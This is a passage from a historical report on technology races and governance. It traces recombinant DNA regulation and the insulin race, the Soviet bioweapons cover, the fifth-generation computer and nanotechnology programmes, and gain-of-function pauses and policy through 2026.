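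Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that Asilomar is widely regarded as a success in governing a technology under uncertainty. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, was less satisfied with the guidelines that followed. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that they needed revising within six months, partly because molecular biologists had drawn them up without enough advice from experts on infection. But there was no procedure for changing them, so they barely changed for two and a half years. They also made it harder to do the experiments that could have shown whether the danger was real.

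### The hearings in Cambridge

Harvard planned to build a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-highest level, in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a public hearing on the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it, and Harvard biologists testified on both sides. The council halted the higher-risk work and appointed a board of citizens, including a nurse, a nun and the owner of a heating-oil business, to study the question.

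After months of hearing from scientists, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Although the residents had no grants or careers at stake, they did not ask for a ban. But the halt had lasted about seven months, and other towns and states were considering their own rules. Universities began to fear that an experiment allowed in one town might be banned in the next.

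### Promises of insulin against the bills in Congress

Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out. In February 1977 members of Congress began introducing bills to cover everyone, but none became law. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the Congress that sat in 1977 and 1978, and Cook-Deegan counts 16 over several years.

Scientists were open to some legislation. Fields reported that August in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had asked Congress in the spring for uniform national standards because they disliked the local ones more. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would let federal law override rules like Cambridge's. A congressional aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's article *Playing to Win* called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

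The Senate bill Edward Kennedy drafted turned many of these scientists against legislation. It would have set up an 11-member national commission, mostly non-biologists, to license and inspect laboratories. Violators could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opposed the bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist, put together what he called "an amazing coalition" against it. More than two dozen groups, including the American Society for Microbiology and the Association of American Medical Colleges, agreed on a common set of principles.

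Insulin was the opponents' best example of what regulation might delay. People with diabetes were injecting insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle, and some forecasters expected demand to outgrow supply. In January 1977 a Stanford biochemist on the NIH's advisory committee chose insulin to make the case because biologists could already list the steps needed to produce it in bacteria. He argued that the only known effect of a federal regulator would be to hold back benefits to health and farming. By October Berg was also opposing the House bill, arguing that it would delay rewards that were sure to come.

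Supporters also made vaguer promises, such as new vaccines and cereals that would fertilise themselves by taking nitrogen from the air. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, by a group critical of the research, listed a breakthrough in world food production among the promised benefits. Opponents of the bills also warned that strict American rules would drive research, and later industry, abroad.

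Critics had a reasonable answer to the argument about insulin. According to a critique in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the supposed insulin shortage was a shortage of pigs, and slaughterhouses could collect more of the pancreases they already had. Pig insulin differs from human insulin by one amino acid and suited most patients. A year's delay would therefore have done few patients serious harm, unless the shortage came sooner than anyone forecast.

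It is hard to say how much these promises helped defeat the bills. Zimmerman writes in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper, that Congress never disagreed about using the NIH's safety standards. Amendments about procedure brought down the bills, while university administrators and environmental groups fought over the power to override local rules. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons for the bills' loss of momentum, including the lobbying and growing agreement that the danger was low. He adds that the first cloning successes "shifted some attention from possible risks to obvious benefits". Kennedy abandoned his bill in September 1977, citing new evidence that bacteria could splice foreign DNA without human help.

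Because the bills failed, private companies had no legal duty to follow any of the guidelines. Drug companies said they were complying voluntarily, according to a trade-press clipping that the patent administrator Fornell (1977) sent to a colleague. Fornell also offered to help with lobbying. The promise helped keep a rule from being written, unlike in the case of the nuclear liability cap. But a real change in scientific opinion also contributed, and it's doubtful that either would have been enough alone.

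### San Francisco and the uncertified vector

Three teams led the race to make insulin with bacteria. Walter Gilbert ran one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran another at the University of California, San Francisco. The third belonged to Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in 1976. The winner could expect scientific fame, patents and probably a contract with Eli Lilly, which sold most of the insulin in the United States. According to Cook-Deegan, the rivals competed "day-by-day, hour-by-hour", while the NIH committee that approved their tools met once a quarter.

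In January 1977 that committee approved a new vector called pBR322, subject to more data. Boyer, whose laboratory had made it, phoned the news to San Francisco, where a colleague told the researcher Axel Ullrich. Ullrich apparently didn't know that the vector also needed a certificate from the NIH director. He began using it to clone the rat insulin gene, and by early March he had the gene. Goodman had just heard from an NIH official that the vector was still uncertified. Rutter discussed the problem by phone with the NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. After the NIH certified another vector on 18 April, he repeated the work with that one.

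Rutter and Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when Science reported it on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other researchers then questioned how the San Francisco group had worked so fast under the guidelines, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments.

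A federal judge examined the episode again in 1995, in a patent case between the University of California and Lilly. According to the ruling, which Cook-Deegan reprints in part, the researchers learned on 4 February that the vector was uncertified but kept working with the clones until at least 3 March. Goodman telephoned Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech on the 12th. Three days later, in his notes on a call to Genentech, he wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results, and that the data published in June had come from the uncertified vector.

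Rutter and Goodman disputed this account, and Gilbert, an old rival who testified for Lilly, provided much of the scientific evidence against them. In 1997 an appeal court overturned the finding that the conduct made the patent unenforceable, because the choice of vector did not affect whether the invention was patentable. But Goodman's notes are still good evidence of what he was thinking about in March 1977, and they concern a deal and a patent rather than people with diabetes.

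The physical danger was small. Tests reported in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was safer than the vectors already in use, and the NIH certified it in July. The researchers had good reason to expect this result, so the risk they accepted was mostly that of getting caught. Waiting for the result would have delayed them by months in a close race.

Concealing the breach may have had a larger effect than the breach itself. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have changed the outcome in the spring of 1977, when Congress was considering bills to impose strict controls. Instead, legislators heard that spring about a major step toward cheap insulin. By the time a Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter and Boyer in November, Kennedy had already abandoned his bill.

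### Porton Down and the Genentech result

Cloning the rat insulin gene was practice for cloning the human one, which was more useful but fell under stricter rules because biologists thought human DNA was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. The work required a P4 laboratory, and Harvard's new one was only P3. Gilbert's group could not get into an American P4 laboratory in time, so in September 1978 they flew to Porton Down, a British military site built for research on germ warfare. They worked there for several weeks under elaborate precautions, then found that rat material had contaminated their samples and they had cloned rat insulin again.

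The scientists went abroad for a laboratory secure enough to satisfy American rules, so their trip hardly fits the warning that regulation would drive scientists to countries with looser rules.

Genentech avoided the problem by using artificial genes instead of human DNA. Its partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles built the two short genes for insulin from chemicals, following the hormone's known structure. Artificial genes could not carry hidden viruses, so the work did not need a P4 laboratory. Separate bacteria made the two halves of the molecule, and in August 1978 Genentech's David Goeddel joined them into human insulin. Lilly signed a contract with the company within days, and Genentech announced the result on 6 September.

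The guidelines thus influenced who won by handicapping Harvard, which wanted to use natural human DNA, and favouring Genentech, whose method regulators considered safer. The safer method was also faster here, unlike in the example of the two developers, where rushing can win by saving time. The rules were not Genentech's only reason for choosing the method, since it had already used it in 1977 to make a smaller hormone.

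The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) predicted that bacterial insulin would be almost unlimited and cheap, and would go far towards winning over the public. Investors were convinced before Genentech had any product on the market. When the company first sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980, the price rose from $35 to as much as $88 within the first hour. The US Food and Drug Administration approved bacterial insulin, under the name Humulin, in October 1982, after a review of only about five months.

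Humulin at first cost more than insulin from animals, and for most patients it worked about equally well. Gene splicing was also not the only way to make human insulin, since the Danish company Novo began selling a version made by chemically altering pig insulin in 1982. But the promise of a plentiful supply eventually came true, and bacteria and yeast now make nearly all the world's insulin. A recombinant vaccine against hepatitis B followed in 1986, but farmers still do not have wheat that makes its own fertiliser.

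The desire to be first led to a worse breach of the rules in July 1980. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university's review board was still considering his plan. The board rejected it the day after he treated the second patient. Four outside experts had called the experiment premature. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline had never tested the full procedure in animals and told neither patient that he was using recombinant DNA. Cline said he had acted in the patients' interest, but a better-tested treatment was on its way, and both patients later benefited from it. Cline lost several research grants and resigned as head of his department.

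### Two explanations for the looser rules

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, exempting many experiments and lowering the precautions required for others. It relaxed them further in the early 1980s. Berg and many of his colleagues said new evidence had shown that their fears were exaggerated. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gives more weight to commercial interests and to fear of falling behind other countries. She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained when the controls were relaxed.

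Part of the new evidence came from a meeting of experts on bacteria and infection in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that a piece of foreign DNA could not make K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, cause an epidemic. This answered the most alarming fear, but some participants later complained that the published summary had neglected another, that K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

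Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the danger directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. They concluded that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Critics thought the results were less clear than the NIH's announcement suggested. The study had also been slow to start, partly because an opponent of the research had sued to stop it.

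The dates partly support both explanations. Prominent biologists were already calling the risks exaggerated in January 1977, when Genentech was less than a year old and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to lobby for. They could have been protecting their own freedom to work, but that is not the motive Wright stresses. But Rowe and Martin published their results in March 1979, two months after the first big revision, so the NIH did not wait for the experiment it had commissioned to settle the matter.

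Wright's account is stronger for the years after 1979. The Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium in June 1980, and share prices soared that autumn. The NIH committee began reviewing production plans that Genentech and Lilly submitted voluntarily, and Fredrickson was later pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between laboratory and factory. This safety committee had clearly accepted the promise of benefit. Several industrial countries also relaxed their rules around the same time. They may have been responding to the same evidence, or each may have feared falling behind the others.

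New evidence probably explains why officials started to loosen the rules, and competition helps explain how far and how fast they went. Laboratories have since done an enormous number of splicing experiments without the epidemic that people feared in 1974. This vindicates Berg's later opinion about the danger, but it doesn't show what moved officials in 1980 or make the original caution foolish. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977, as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most.

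### The Soviet programme behind a civilian agency

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. By then their government had secretly begun applying the new biology to weapons, although in 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, which was attached to the civilian microbiology industry and officially made vaccines and other medicines. Some of its institutes did make them, which made it a convincing cover for weapons work. At its height Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people.

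The leading scientific advocate of the Soviet biological weapons programme was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Soviet genetics had suffered under Stalin, when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's crank theories, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He and his allies told the leadership that the West was far ahead in molecular biology and that gene splicing would transform biological weapons. The prospect of weapons persuaded Soviet leaders, who used the promise of medicine mainly to hide the programme from outsiders. American biologists, by contrast, had promised Congress insulin to keep the government from regulating their laboratories.

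The scientists at Asilomar could not have prevented this. They had agreed on how to avoid accidents in open research and deliberately left weapons off the agenda. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Many Soviet officials had justified the programme to themselves as a race, believing the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969.

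## Fifth-generation computers and nanotechnology, 1981 to 2010: government races begun by forecasts

In the 1980s and again around 2000, governments also spent heavily to keep up with one another on civilian technologies that did not exist yet. Each race began with a government forecast, so these cases show that a promise can start a race before anyone has a working product or weapon.

### Japan's reasoning machines

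In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had named the earlier generations after their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but the fifth would differ in what it could do. People would talk to it in ordinary language or show it pictures, and it would answer by reasoning from a large store of knowledge. The planners also promised machine translation, and argued that such computers would help Japan save energy and care for an ageing population. Newman (1983), in *New Generation computing*, an online post, contrasted these social aims with the priorities of the American programme that followed.

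The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Each such step is a logical inference. Computers of the time performed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences per second. MITI wanted 100 million to a billion, from a machine with about 1,000 processors. Logic programming seemed to suit such a machine because different processors could try different rules at the same time.

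Logic programming and parallel processing proved hard to combine. Prolog, the leading logic language, tries one rule and backs up to try another if the first leads nowhere, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. Koichi Furukawa, whose account of the project appears in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, called Prolog's lack of concurrency a serious problem. The researchers switched to a language in which a process that has chosen a rule cannot go back and try another. This made parallel computing easier but gave up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the name of the new "kernel" language suggests that its designers hoped to restore the search later, but the language remained basically the same until the project ended.

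A new institute, ICOT, opened in April 1982 with a staff of 52, most on loan from companies and government laboratories. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* that ICOT planned to spend $450 million in its first five years. It spent much less. Its budget for the first three years was 8 billion yen, about $35 million at the time. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total for all 11 years at 54 billion yen, or $417 million.

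MITI also wanted Japan to stop copying foreign technology. Japanese firms had caught up with American ones largely by building on foreign designs. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the American AI pioneer John McCarthy described the project as an attempt to break this habit, which many Japanese thought was losing the country respect.

### From promise to threat

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck accepted Japan's promise. They predicted that the new computers would be "an engine for the new wealth of nations" (quoted in Lehmann-Haupt's 1983 New York Times review) and warned that the United States might become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society". They also argued that even if Japan missed its goals, it would probably achieve enough to make competing with it pointless.

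McCorduck imagined a "geriatric robot" that would bathe an old man, wheel him into the sun and listen to the same stories again and again. Such a robot would have been as useful in the United States as in Japan. It threatened Americans only if one assumed that the first country to build it would keep most of the market. Feigenbaum had a stake in the argument because he had co-founded a company that sold expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. He and McCorduck wanted the government to create a national centre for knowledge technology.

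The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already planning a large AI programme. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought the technology's merits would win it support. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, preferred to present Japan as a rival. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he claimed to have gone to Japan to gather material for the argument.

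DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) asked for about $600 million over five years. It promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle, along with gains in "economic strength". Congress approved the programme that December. Another office report, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, expected the programme to raise federal spending on AI and related hardware from about $30 million a year to $120 million. The number of researchers could not grow as fast, because the leading universities had about 60 academics in the three most relevant branches of AI, who trained some 30 PhDs a year.

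American companies responded by pooling their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, which cost roughly $50 million to $75 million a year. Rivals that cooperate can face antitrust suits, so in 1984 Congress limited the damages that joint research ventures might have to pay. The rule that Congress loosened out of fear of Japan protected competition, not safety.

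Japan had invited Britain to discuss joining its project. The British delegates returned from Tokyo calling for a national programme instead. They expected the American response to Japan to be at least as great a competitive threat as Japan. The British government launched the Alvey Programme, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT, which required partners from at least two countries in each project.

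| Programme | Period | Approximate money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1993 | $417 million spent |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion in extra spending |
| Alvey, Britain | five years from 1984 | $525 million planned, over 40% of it from industry |
| ESPRIT, European Community | five years from 1984 | $1.3 billion planned, about half of it from industry |

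Even without MCC, the three responses came to about $2.8 billion, nearly seven times what Japan spent. Some of this money would probably have gone into chips and software anyway, because Europe's trade in information technology had gone from a surplus in 1975 to a deficit of about $10 billion in 1982. But Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that government delegations left the Tokyo conference convinced that Japan organised research better and might come to lead the world in computers. He credits the conference with prompting both ESPRIT and Alvey.

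### What the money bought

ICOT built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but not a machine that could hold a conversation. An official of the centre that had planned the project judged that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent". In June 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

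Few people could use the software at first, because much of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. Ordinary microprocessors sold in huge numbers and improved so quickly that specialised hardware lost its advantage. MITI had to pay for two more years of work to move the programs to standard computers. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), the Japanese companies that had lent ICOT their engineers refused to turn its hardware into products.

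MITI had asked foreign scientists to evaluate the project, and several defended it. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) described its economic impact as "probably close to zero" but argued that basic research should not be judged by that measure. He thought the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the project's final targets. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but the vision had helped win the budget and had alarmed other governments. Treleaven called the project a major success, largely because other governments had learned from it how to organise research jointly.

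Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either. Roland and Shiman quote a participant who said in 1985, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." That year the programme's self-driving vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at walking pace. It got faster, but DARPA gave up on it before the end of the decade. A new office director, Jack Schwartz, cut spending on AI after 1987, and the programme's managers moved their effort to parallel supercomputers, where they had made real progress.

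Britain's Alvey programme ended in 1990, the year Fujitsu of Japan bought 80% of ICL, the largest British computer maker. MCC lasted until 2000 but did not give American firms the lead its founders had wanted. ESPRIT continued in new phases until 1998 and built lasting links between European companies and universities, though American firms still dominated the market for computers and software.

Governments accepted little physical danger in this race because hardly anything dangerous was built. DARPA did, however, write in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles would have to be so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected that no program could be trusted to handle a situation its designers had not foreseen. The machines never became good enough for the Pentagon to have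 to decide whether to rely on them.

### A trillion dollars by 2015

Nanotechnology means making and using structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Some materials behave differently at this scale. Gold particles can look red, for example, and carbon tubes a few nanometres wide are far stronger than steel for their weight.

In March 1999 Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative at the White House. When President Clinton announced it in January 2000, he spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of finding tumours only a few cells across, though he added that some goals might take 20 years or more. A foundation workshop that September forecast that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging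 nanotechnology now available* acknowledges that critics challenged the estimate because such products were unknown at the time.

Roco and his colleagues built the forecast by asking experts, many of them in large companies, how much of each industry's output would depend on nanotechnology. The total included about $340 billion of materials, $300 billion of electronics and $180 billion of medicines. Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, puts the market in 2000 at about $30 billion and its workforce at 60,000. To reach $1 trillion, the market had to grow by about 26% a year for 15 years. The accompanying forecast of 2 million workers implies the same growth rate.

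The total also depended on what counted as nanotechnology. A $30,000 car with a nanoscale coating worth $100 could add either $30,000 or $100 to the market, depending on whether the whole car or only the coating was counted. The forecast counted finished products, so it included a large part of the electronics industry, where chip makers following Moore's law were about to shrink their circuits below 100 nanometres with or without a nanotechnology programme.

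Estimates of the nanotechnology market in 2009 varied widely with the method used. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, put it at about $250 billion, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony* (2011) cites a narrower count of $11.6 billion. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* reports that sales of nanomaterials themselves were only $413 million in 2005. It also quotes a consultancy's white paper, itself critical of the hype, that inflated the 2 million workers to 200 million.

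Later forecasts were no easier to check. One put the value added at $920 billion, but a National Academies review, *Tracking and Benchmarking Progress*, could not verify its basis. By the broad method, the trillion-dollar forecast still came true early. PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* describes a survey that found more than $1 trillion in revenue from "nano-enabled" products in 2013. That figure counts revenue from products that contain nanotechnology, so it doesn't measure how much wealth the nanotechnology itself created.

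Governments increased spending on nanotechnology before they knew whether the forecasts were right. In 1997 the United States, Japan and western Europe were each spending about $120 million a year, so nobody had a clear lead. American advocates of the National Nanotechnology Initiative presented this as a reason to hurry. The US federal budget for nanotechnology rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Government spending worldwide rose from roughly $430 million in 1997 to more than $4 billion in 2005, by which time dozens of countries had programmes.

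### Self-copying machines and loose particles

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the first widely read call to stop, a Wired essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared technologies that could copy themselves, because a single mistake or malicious act might then spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research.

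Joy had taken much of this fear from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made nanotechnology famous. Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would put molecules together piece by piece and could build almost anything, including more assemblers. They might make goods nearly free and repair diseased cells, but the same machines might also escape and turn living things into copies of themselves, a disaster known as "grey goo".

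Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that nobody could build Drexler's assembler. He said its fingers would be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them to control a chemical reaction, and that the atoms they handled would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley answered that these machines work in water and can make only certain kinds of material. In their last published exchange, in December 2003, he accused Drexler of frightening children.

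Smalley was also one of the initiative's best advocates. In 1999, while being treated for the cancer that killed him in 2005, he told Congress that nanotechnology would one day defeat the disease, though he might not live to see it. His argument let officials go on promising new medicines and materials while dismissing grey goo as fantasy. The law that Congress passed in December 2003 to authorise $3.7 billion for the programme reflected this change. An earlier version had ordered a study of whether Drexler's "molecular manufacturing" was feasible, but the final version replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already did.

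On the science, the officials were probably right not to worry. Nobody has built anything close to a general-purpose assembler, and in 2004 Drexler himself wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines. But once people associated nanotechnology's risks with grey goo, it was easier to overlook a more ordinary risk. Factories were starting to make particles small enough to pass deep into the lungs, and toxicologists knew little about their effects there.

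In 2002 the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had safety rules, but no government agreed. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, reporting at the government's request, also rejected a moratorium and considered self-copying machines too remote to regulate. But they recommended that regulators treat loose nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories avoid releasing them, and that independent scientists assess them before companies put them in products such as cosmetics.

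In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would not treat a nanoscale version of an already listed chemical as new if its molecules were the same. The government was therefore funding research into nanoscale materials because they behaved differently, while regulating many of them as if they did not. Joly had seen technologies in other fields described as both new and familiar in this way.

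In 2005 the initiative reported spending about $35 million, or 3% of its total, on health and environmental risks. Andrew Maynard, a scientist at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, reviewed the projects and found that only about $11 million, or about 1% of the total, was highly relevant to those risks. By 2010 the official share had risen to about 5%. In 2008, researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes could cause the same kind of damage as asbestos when injected into the abdomens of mice. The experiment required only technology that already existed in 2000, the year of Clinton's announcement.

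### What the forecasts did

The promise was only one cause of each race. Strategic Computing also suited the Reagan administration's military build-up, ESPRIT was partly a response to a trade deficit, and Japan, Europe and the United States were already spending similar sums on nanotechnology before Roco's forecast. But military fear explains little of the nanotechnology race, and the first profits were years away. Prestige and the hope of future markets explain it better, and both depended on people believing the forecasts.

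Nobody could inspect a rival's fifth-generation computer, so politicians judged the rival by its budget and plans. Budgets are a poor guide, because a government can raise one without getting closer to its goal. Even so, each increase looked like evidence that the other side knew something they did not. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's claim that even a partial Japanese success would be decisive made it harder still to wait for results. In today's rivalry over AI, by contrast, politicians can try the other side's products.

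The two races ended differently, partly because of how their promoters had worded the forecasts. The forecast that ICOT's computers would converse had plainly failed by 1992, and Japan's project stopped frightening people. The nanotechnology forecast could hardly fail, because it counted any product with a small enough component, and the American programme levelled off after 2010 as an ordinary part of the research budget. The programme also helped to pay for some real successes, such as research on the fatty nanoparticles that later carried mRNA vaccines into cells.

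## Pathogen research and mirror life, 2011 to 2026: when promised benefits did and did not win

No government agreed to pause nanotechnology when campaigners asked for it in 2002. But work did stop for a time in two fields of biology, even though supporters were promising medical benefits. The first, often called gain-of-function research, makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. Its researchers paused only after they had made the viruses that caused the alarm, and officials then argued about rules for more than a decade. The second is research toward mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Several scientists who had hoped to create mirror life turned against it while it was probably still at least ten years away.

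### Bird flu in ferrets

In late 2011 the public learned that two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had each made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects.

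Supporters promised better surveillance and better vaccines. If biologists knew which changes let bird flu spread among mammals, health officials could look for those changes in viruses from poultry and act before an outbreak. They could also choose more wisely which strains to prepare vaccines against.

Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that these benefits were small or available by safer means. Laboratories examined only a small share of the viruses in the world's poultry, often long after collection. A change that made one strain dangerous might do nothing in another, so a list of warning signs could mislead. Manufacturers could prepare vaccines from viruses already found in nature, and researchers could answer many of the same questions by studying single viral proteins, which cannot infect anyone.

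Supporters answered that only tests of a complete virus in a living animal could show whether bird flu could spread between mammals at all, which some virologists had doubted. Showing that it could was a real scientific result, but it was harder to show that this result protected anyone. American health officials added the findings to a checklist for judging new H5N1 strains, which helps only if they find a strain early and act on it.

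The two sides disagreed even more about the danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory did such work. Fouchier's calculation, which accounted for his laboratory's precautions, implied less than one such accident in billions of years. These estimates differed so widely that they could support almost any policy, as did the reactor accident estimates of 1957.

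### Pauses that ended in permission

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days to explain its benefits and their precautions. They expected to resume afterward, but the pause lasted about a year. A board of biosecurity advisers to the US government had asked Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to leave their methods out of their papers. During the pause, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, partly because the details might help surveillance. In this case, the promised benefit helped to get the research published in full.

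The next pause followed a run of laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both weakened confidence in laboratory safety. That October the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The decision halted 21 projects, though the NIH let ten continue during the next three years.

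The government's biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a committee to review that part. After COVID-19, the Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. The table compares how officials handled benefits at each stage, up to the Trump administration's 2026 policy.

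| Decision | What counted as a benefit | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012–13 | Nobody weighed benefits formally; researchers undertook to explain them | The researchers |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | An urgent need for public health or national security, as grounds for an exception | The head of the funding agency |
| Review process, 2017 | Any benefit to society that justified the risk, if no safer method would work as well | A government committee, in private |
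| Policy of 2024 | Much the same as in 2017, for more kinds of research | The researcher's institution, then the government |
| Policy of 2026 | Mainly help in developing vaccines and treatments, for borderline research | The researcher's institution, then an independent board |

The 2017 rules did not apply to routine surveillance or to making vaccines, so the activities with the clearest benefits never needed the committee's approval. The committee reviewed research whose benefits were in dispute, and it approved new bird flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The approvals became public in early 2019. The government did not name the committee's members or publish their reasoning, so outsiders could not tell how they had weighed a hoped-for vaccine against a possible pandemic.

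### The executive order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a CRS briefing for Congress. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the policy within 120 days. In June, the NIH gave universities and other institutions 12 days to search their projects for such research (Elliott, 2025).

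The administration justified the order by citing the danger of accidents. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), said that such accidents had probably caused COVID-19. Scientists still dispute this, and many think the evidence points to infected animals. The fact sheet also promised that the order would not impede American innovation.

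The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late and is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could lead to any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, if the consequences for society could be serious. The ban rests on the view that the benefits of some experiments do not outweigh the risks "in any circumstance". Yet a footnote to the definition of the banned research adds that its possible contribution to medical treatments "should be weighed" against the harm. A scientist who hopes to develop a vaccine may therefore be unable to tell whether the potential benefit exempts an experiment from the ban.

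For borderline research, the scientist and a committee at the same institution must assess the risks and benefits in writing. A new independent board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The board must name its members and publish a yearly report, which addresses the old complaint about secrecy. Institutions must also review each approved project's safety plan every year, but nobody has to check whether the research produced the promised benefit.

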